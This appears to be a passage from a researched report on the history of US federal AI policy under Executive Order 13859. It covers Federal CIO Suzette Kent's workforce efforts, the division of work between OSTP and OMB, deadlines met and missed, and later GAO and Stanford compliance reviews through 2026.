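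Accounts differ on how many graduates moved into new jobs. Government Executive's *Merit Board Offers Advice to Fix Reskilling Program* reported in January 2020 that no one had switched jobs. In FedScoop's *As the Cyber Reskilling Academy’s second cohort moves on, trainers reflect*, Comtech, which trained the second cohort, said 20% of its graduates had been picked for cybersecurity positions. Both may be right, since Government Executive described only the first cohort's course. Even if Comtech was right, the academy moved about four of the roughly 50 people it trained into new jobs.

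Kent said in August that placing graduates in open jobs had not been the aim. "It wasn't like we were out shopping to match this open role," she told reporters. The program was meant to show whether employees wanted the training and could complete it, and some graduates used their new skills in their existing jobs. But in April, a program official had told MeriTalk that "we actually want to place them at agencies". The academy showed that many federal workers wanted to retrain and some could do it quickly, but that training alone would not get them into the vacancies Kent described.

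### Kent's testimony in 2023 and 2025

After leaving government, Kent raised the workforce problem again with Congress. In *Testimony of Suzette K. Kent*, Kent (2023) asked OPM to move faster toward skills-based hiring for technology jobs that have an industry certification. This would have helped the academy's graduates, who had certifications but not the required time in grade. She said a lack of skilled people sometimes slowed modernization projects even after agencies approved them. She also warned that the dangers of old computer systems were growing as the use of AI became more sophisticated.

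By April 2025 Kent saw AI as a way to replace agencies' old computer systems. She told a House subcommittee about a Department of Housing and Urban Development project to translate 11 million lines of old code into a modern language. The tools of the time were only 75% to 80% accurate, so people had to finish the work by hand, and the project took several years and more than $5 million. Kent said newer tools were often 97% or 98% accurate and could do the job in months for a tenth of the price, according to the transcript in the House Oversight Committee's *Unlocking Government Efficiency Through IT Modernization* (2025). This was an estimate, and she also told the subcommittee that she worked directly with many of the companies that make such tools.

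Kent thought agencies still needed skilled employees. She said AI "still requires someone who understands the mission" and called training the federal workforce the last piece of the puzzle.

### Federal staffing and AI in 2025 and 2026

At the same hearing, Representative Shontel Brown said the government had cut more than 200,000 probationary employees that year, many of them technology experts. Erie Meyer, a former chief technologist at two agencies who testified at the Democrats' invitation, said the administration had fired AI and security specialists or driven them out. The cuts give some support to the critics of 2019, who had expected automation and staff cuts to go together. But they came from the administration's drive to shrink government, so they are not evidence that AI destroys more jobs than it creates.

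Moving technical workers between agencies and hiring them has remained difficult. OPM ran a program that let federal cybersecurity employees work temporarily at other agencies. It drew 634 applicants, but only eight completed an assignment before OPM effectively halted the program, according to GAO's *Cyber Workforce* (2026). The current administration has a new program, Tech Force, to recruit technologists, but Mattingley wrote in *From the trenches* (2026) that federal hiring had not become easier and that agencies still lacked the resources to hire by skill.

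Some of what Kent predicted about daily work has happened. A State Department official estimated in October 2026 that the department's chatbot saved people about two hours a week, and new foreign service officers now learn to use AI in their training (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Kent had also expected automation to free employees for better work, but the Agriculture Department lost staff first. Rudolf Rojas, an IT official there, said cutbacks had left too few people to keep a human involved in AI tasks, so the department would have to let the tools do the work and "report back to us".

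## How did OMB and OSTP divide the work, and what was delivered?

OSTP led the American AI Initiative and spoke for it in public. OMB had most of the power to make agencies act, because it oversees their budget requests, regulations, data and technology.

### Strategy at OSTP, powers at OMB

The initiative's main spokespeople were Kelvin Droegemeier, OSTP's director; Michael Kratsios, by then the U.S. chief technology officer; and Lynne Parker, OSTP's assistant director for AI. In late 2019, Kratsios explained why research was hard to coordinate across government. "We don't have a Ministry of Science," he said, according to the press report on CSET's website.

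OSTP worked through committees. *Overview of Administration Activities in Artificial Intelligence* (Parker, 2019) describes three levels. The Select Committee brought together the most senior research officials and advised the White House. A subcommittee of officials with authority over AI research budgets did the operational work, and a working group let AI experts from different agencies share what they knew. OSTP could use these groups to get agencies to agree, but it couldn't cut an agency's budget if the agency did nothing. OMB had more leverage because it prepares the president's budget request.

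Different parts of OMB handled different duties. The data duties fit the Federal CIO's field. The memorandum on regulating AI went to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which reviews agencies' draft regulations. In a June 2019 presentation, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy assigned the memorandum to "OMB/OIRA", and the final version instructed agencies to send their plans to OIRA. There is no sign that Kent led the work on the memorandum.

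### The White House summit of September 2019

On September 9, 2019, the White House held a summit on AI in government. More than 175 people from government, industry and universities attended, according to GovernmentCIO Media's *Federal AI Initiative Focus in White House Summit*. FedScoop's *White House AI Summit focuses on government as a user* reported that the summit concentrated on the government as a user of AI. Little of the order dealt with that subject, but Kent talked about it often.

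Kent spoke at the summit, as did Droegemeier, Kratsios and Ivanka Trump, an adviser to the president. Neither outlet quoted Kent. They gave more space to three agencies that described their own projects:

- Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan said the Pentagon's Joint AI Center was working on tools to track wildfires and assess damage to infrastructure. He thought the United States still had an "awful long way to go" in developing AI.
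- Patricia Flatley Brennan of the National Library of Medicine described a better search algorithm for PubMed, a database of more than 30 million citations. The library had tested it for two years and expected to launch it within two months.
- Charles Keckler of the Department of Health and Human Services described software that looked for outdated regulations. It found that 85% of the department's regulations from before 1990 had never changed. Keckler joked that the word "telegram" was a good clue that one was obsolete.

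All three efforts began before or around the time Trump signed the order. They show that agencies were already using AI, but not that the order prompted them to start.

At the summit, Anil Cheriyan, who ran GSA's technology office, also said the agency would start a community of practice for federal AI users by early October, according to GovLoop's *GSA to Launch AI Community of Practice & Center of Excellence*. The community would support a new AI Center of Excellence. In GSA's existing centers, technical experts worked alongside an agency's own staff. One team had helped the Agriculture Department build an online tool that made it easier for new farmers to apply for loans.

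GSA created the AI center that fall. GSA officials later told GAO, Congress's auditor, that they had worked with OMB and the Office of the Federal CIO to create it (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). This directly links Kent's office to a lasting AI program, though the order did not require the center. By October 2023 the community had about 1,200 members from 60 agencies. GAO confirmed that the center had held events and run working groups, but did not measure whether it helped agencies adopt AI faster.

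### Results outside data and computing

The table covers the order's main results outside data and computing, plus OSTP's first-year report, which the order did not require.

| Result | Responsible | Due | What happened | Before Kent left in July 2020? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan for technical standards | NIST | August 10, 2019 | Issued August 9, 2019 | Yes |
| Plan to protect the American advantage in AI | National security adviser | June 11, 2019 | No public version found | Unclear |
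| First-year report | OSTP | No deadline | Issued February 2020 | Yes |
| Draft memorandum on regulating AI | OMB | Before the final version | Published January 13, 2020 | Yes |
| Final memorandum on regulating AI | OMB | August 10, 2019 | Issued November 17, 2020 | No |
| Agencies' plans under the memorandum | Agencies that regulate AI | May 17, 2021 | Two of six had one by September 2023 | No |

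It is unclear whether the Select Committee delivered its recommendations on AI education, which were due in May 2019.

NIST finished the standards plan a day early. It had asked for public comments on May 1, 2019, and held a workshop with more than 400 people from government and the private sector, GAO found. The plan makes four recommendations to the government and covers nine areas in which AI needs standards, including data, performance testing, safety and risk management. NIST probably had an easier job than OMB, because it already specialized in developing standards, while OMB had to coordinate its memorandum with three other White House offices.

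In September 2019, OSTP released figures that put federal investment in AI research at about $2 billion, nearly double the amount three years earlier, according to the report on CSET's website. The *2016–2019 Progress Report* from NITRD, the program that coordinates federal computing research, documented what agencies had done with their research programs. But the government-wide total does not show whether every agency made yearly estimates for each program, as the order required.

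OSTP expected a draft of the memorandum on regulating AI around June 2019. OMB released it seven months later in its *Request for Comments on a Draft Memorandum* (2020) and took comments until March 13, 2020. The final version appeared about 15 months after its deadline, on the same day as the Select Committee's late report on cloud computing.

The final version, the Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2020), gave agencies ten principles for dealing with private-sector AI. They include public participation, fairness, transparency and safety, but the guidance generally favors restraint. Agencies should consider a new rule only after deciding that federal regulation is necessary, and must avoid holding AI to "an impossibly high standard". They should also consider alternatives such as voluntary standards, or pilot programs that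 exempt a company from some rules.

OMB told agencies to compare the risks of an AI system with those of whatever it would replace. A driverless car that sometimes crashes could still be acceptable if human drivers crash more often. It also told them to regulate more strictly where a failure would do more harm, much as Kent had proposed for automation inside government. But the memorandum does not apply to the government's own use of AI, so it couldn't replace Kent's unpublished policy.

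Brookings's *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms* called the guidance reasoned and its scope reasonable, but raised "real causes for concern" about its long-term effect on regulation. Comparing AI with existing systems is sensible, since those systems also make mistakes. But an agency needs good data on how often an AI system fails, and the company that makes or uses it often holds that data.

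The delay also left the next administration to carry out the guidance. Agencies had until May 17, 2021, four months after Trump's first term ended, to submit their plans. The law firm Wiley pointed this out in *New Guidance on AI Regulations as Federal Agencies Plan Transition* and described OMB's approach as a "relatively light touch".

In February 2020, OSTP published its own report on the initiative's first year. The Federal Laboratory Consortium's *White House Releases American AI Initiative* (2020) lists the achievements the administration claimed, including a call for record investment in AI research, the first international AI principles and the first proposed framework for regulating AI. Inside Global Tech's *Trump Administration Releases American Artificial Intelligence Initiative's One Year Annual Report* (2020), a law-firm summary, also lists limits on new regulations as an area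 of progress.

The regulatory framework was still a draft. The international principles came from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. OECD members approved them in May 2019, but an expert group had started work on them in September 2018, five months before the order.

### Criticism of funding and enforcement

MuckRock's early article *The Trump administration orders government to speed up its use of AI* found few specifics on how the government would pay for the initiative or handle ethical problems. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told MuckRock that the public should be able to comment on how agencies prioritized AI research. MuckRock also mistakenly reported that the order asked for direct public feedback only on federal data, when it also required OMB to seek comments on the regulatory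 memorandum.

Speaking for the administration in 2019, Parker told audiences that AI research funding "must be (and is) prioritized". In the next year's budget, the administration proposed doubling nondefense spending on AI research by fiscal year 2022, according to ExecutiveGov.

This only partly answered the critics. Much of the growth that OSTP reported in September 2019 probably came before the order, and a budget proposal has no effect until Congress provides the money. More research funding also would not pay for agencies to review their regulations. The Interior Department later told GAO that it had not written its plan under OMB's memorandum because it lacked resources.

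Enforcement was weak too. According to the text in the Federal Register, the order sets no penalty for missing a deadline, and outsiders cannot sue to enforce it. OMB could use its influence over budgets to press agencies to comply, but it was late with its own work.

Some agencies did not know which duties applied to them. Much of the order covers only "implementing agencies", which the Select Committee's co-chairs had to choose. OSTP told GAO that it had designated 14 of the 23 civilian agencies in GAO's review, but it never announced the list. OSTP officials thought agencies with a member on the Select Committee should have known. Two agencies told GAO they did not know whether OSTP had chosen them, and another said only that it "appears to be" an implementing agency. OSTP had relied too much on its committees, because telling one official on a committee does not ensure that the agency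 knows.

### Duties from later laws and orders

Later laws and orders added many duties that are easy to confuse with those of Executive Order 13859. The main ones are:

| Source | Main duties |
| --- | --- |
| Executive Order 13859 (February 2019) | Give priority to AI research, open federal data and computing to researchers, and guide the regulation of private-sector AI |
| Executive Order 13960 (December 2020) | Follow common principles when agencies use AI themselves, and publish yearly inventories of those uses |
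| AI in Government Act (December 2020) | OMB guidance on how agencies buy and use AI, a GSA center of excellence, and a job category for federal AI workers |
| National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act (January 2021) | A White House office and an advisory committee on AI, and a NIST framework for managing AI risks |
| Advancing American AI Act (December 2022) | A legal requirement for inventories of agencies' AI uses |

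Executive Order 13960 is much closer to what Kent had been asking for. It required agencies to name an official responsible for AI, check their existing systems against its principles, and fix or retire those that did not comply. It also assigned work to the CIO Council, which wrote the instructions for the inventories in 2021. But Trump signed the order on December 3, 2020, more than four months after Kent left.

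### What later reviews found

*Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, Stanford University, 2022) looked for public evidence that agencies had carried out the 2019 order, Executive Order 13960 and the AI in Government Act, and found it for fewer than 40% of the requirements. It also found that 88% of the agencies examined had not published the plan on their authority to regulate AI that OMB had requested under the 2019 order. Agencies may have done some work without publishing it, so actual compliance could be higher.

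GAO could see more because it had access to officials and internal documents. Between April 2022 and December 2023, it checked compliance with 18 requirements from the AI in Government Act, OMB's regulatory memorandum and the same two orders. It reviewed 23 large civilian agencies and left out the Defense Department, which it had covered in other reports. Ten agencies had met all the requirements that applied to them, and 12 had met some. The remaining agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, was exempt from Executive Order 13960.

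GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, but only five concern the 2019 order. In one, GAO asked OSTP to tell agencies whether they had to follow the regulatory memorandum. In the other four, it asked the departments of Agriculture, Homeland Security, the Interior and Transportation to write their plans under the memorandum. The remaining 30 deal with later duties, especially the inventories, so the total is a poor measure of how well agencies carried out the 2019 order.

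GAO's results on the 2019 order were mixed. It found that NIST had fully met the requirement for a standards plan, and it counted OMB's memorandum as implemented even though the memorandum was 15 months late. GAO did not assess the order's directives on data and computing, so its review does not show how well the duties closest to Kent's job were carried out.

Only six agencies told GAO that they had authority to regulate uses of AI, and two of them, Health and Human Services and Justice, had written plans. Sixteen others, including the Labor Department and the Environmental Protection Agency, reported no such authority. OMB's wording may be part of the reason, because the order told agencies to review any authorities "relevant to applications of AI", but OMB asked for laws "specifically governing" AI regulation. A department that oversees employers under a general labor law could therefore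 report that it had no such law.

OSTP disagreed with the recommendation to publish a list, and GAO had heard of no progress on it by July 2024. A year later, agencies had carried out four of the 35 recommendations, including the one on the Transportation Department's plan, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

In the 2025 report, GAO listed 94 current AI requirements that applied across the government, but did not check whether agencies were meeting them. Thirteen come from the 2019 order and three from Executive Order 13960. The 13 mostly require agencies to favor AI in research, open their data and share computing time. None of the 13 is assigned to OMB, because GAO left out one-time duties whose deadlines had passed. OMB has 15 duties on the list, all from later laws, orders and memoranda.

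### The order's standing in 2026

Executive Order 13859 appears to remain in force. GAO stated in September 2025 that it "remains in effect", and no later order revoking it has turned up. At least one part is obsolete, because the Select Committee is supposed to advise the National Council for the American Worker, which no longer exists.

Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed in January 2025, has a similar title but did not replace the 2019 order. It called for a new AI action plan and a revision of OMB's guidance on how agencies use and buy AI. In December 2025, Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* to limit state regulation of AI. OMB had made a milder suggestion in its 2020 memorandum, that agencies might use their powers against burdensome state laws.

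The 2019 order now has little to do with how agencies run their own AI programs. They follow newer OMB memoranda and coordinate through the Chief AI Officers Council, which the Biden administration created and the Trump administration kept. *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) reports that the number of agencies with AI contracts rose from 17 in 2022 to 28 in 2026. It lists Clare Martorana and Gregory Barbaccia, two of Kent's successors as Federal CIO, as council members under Biden and Trump respectively.
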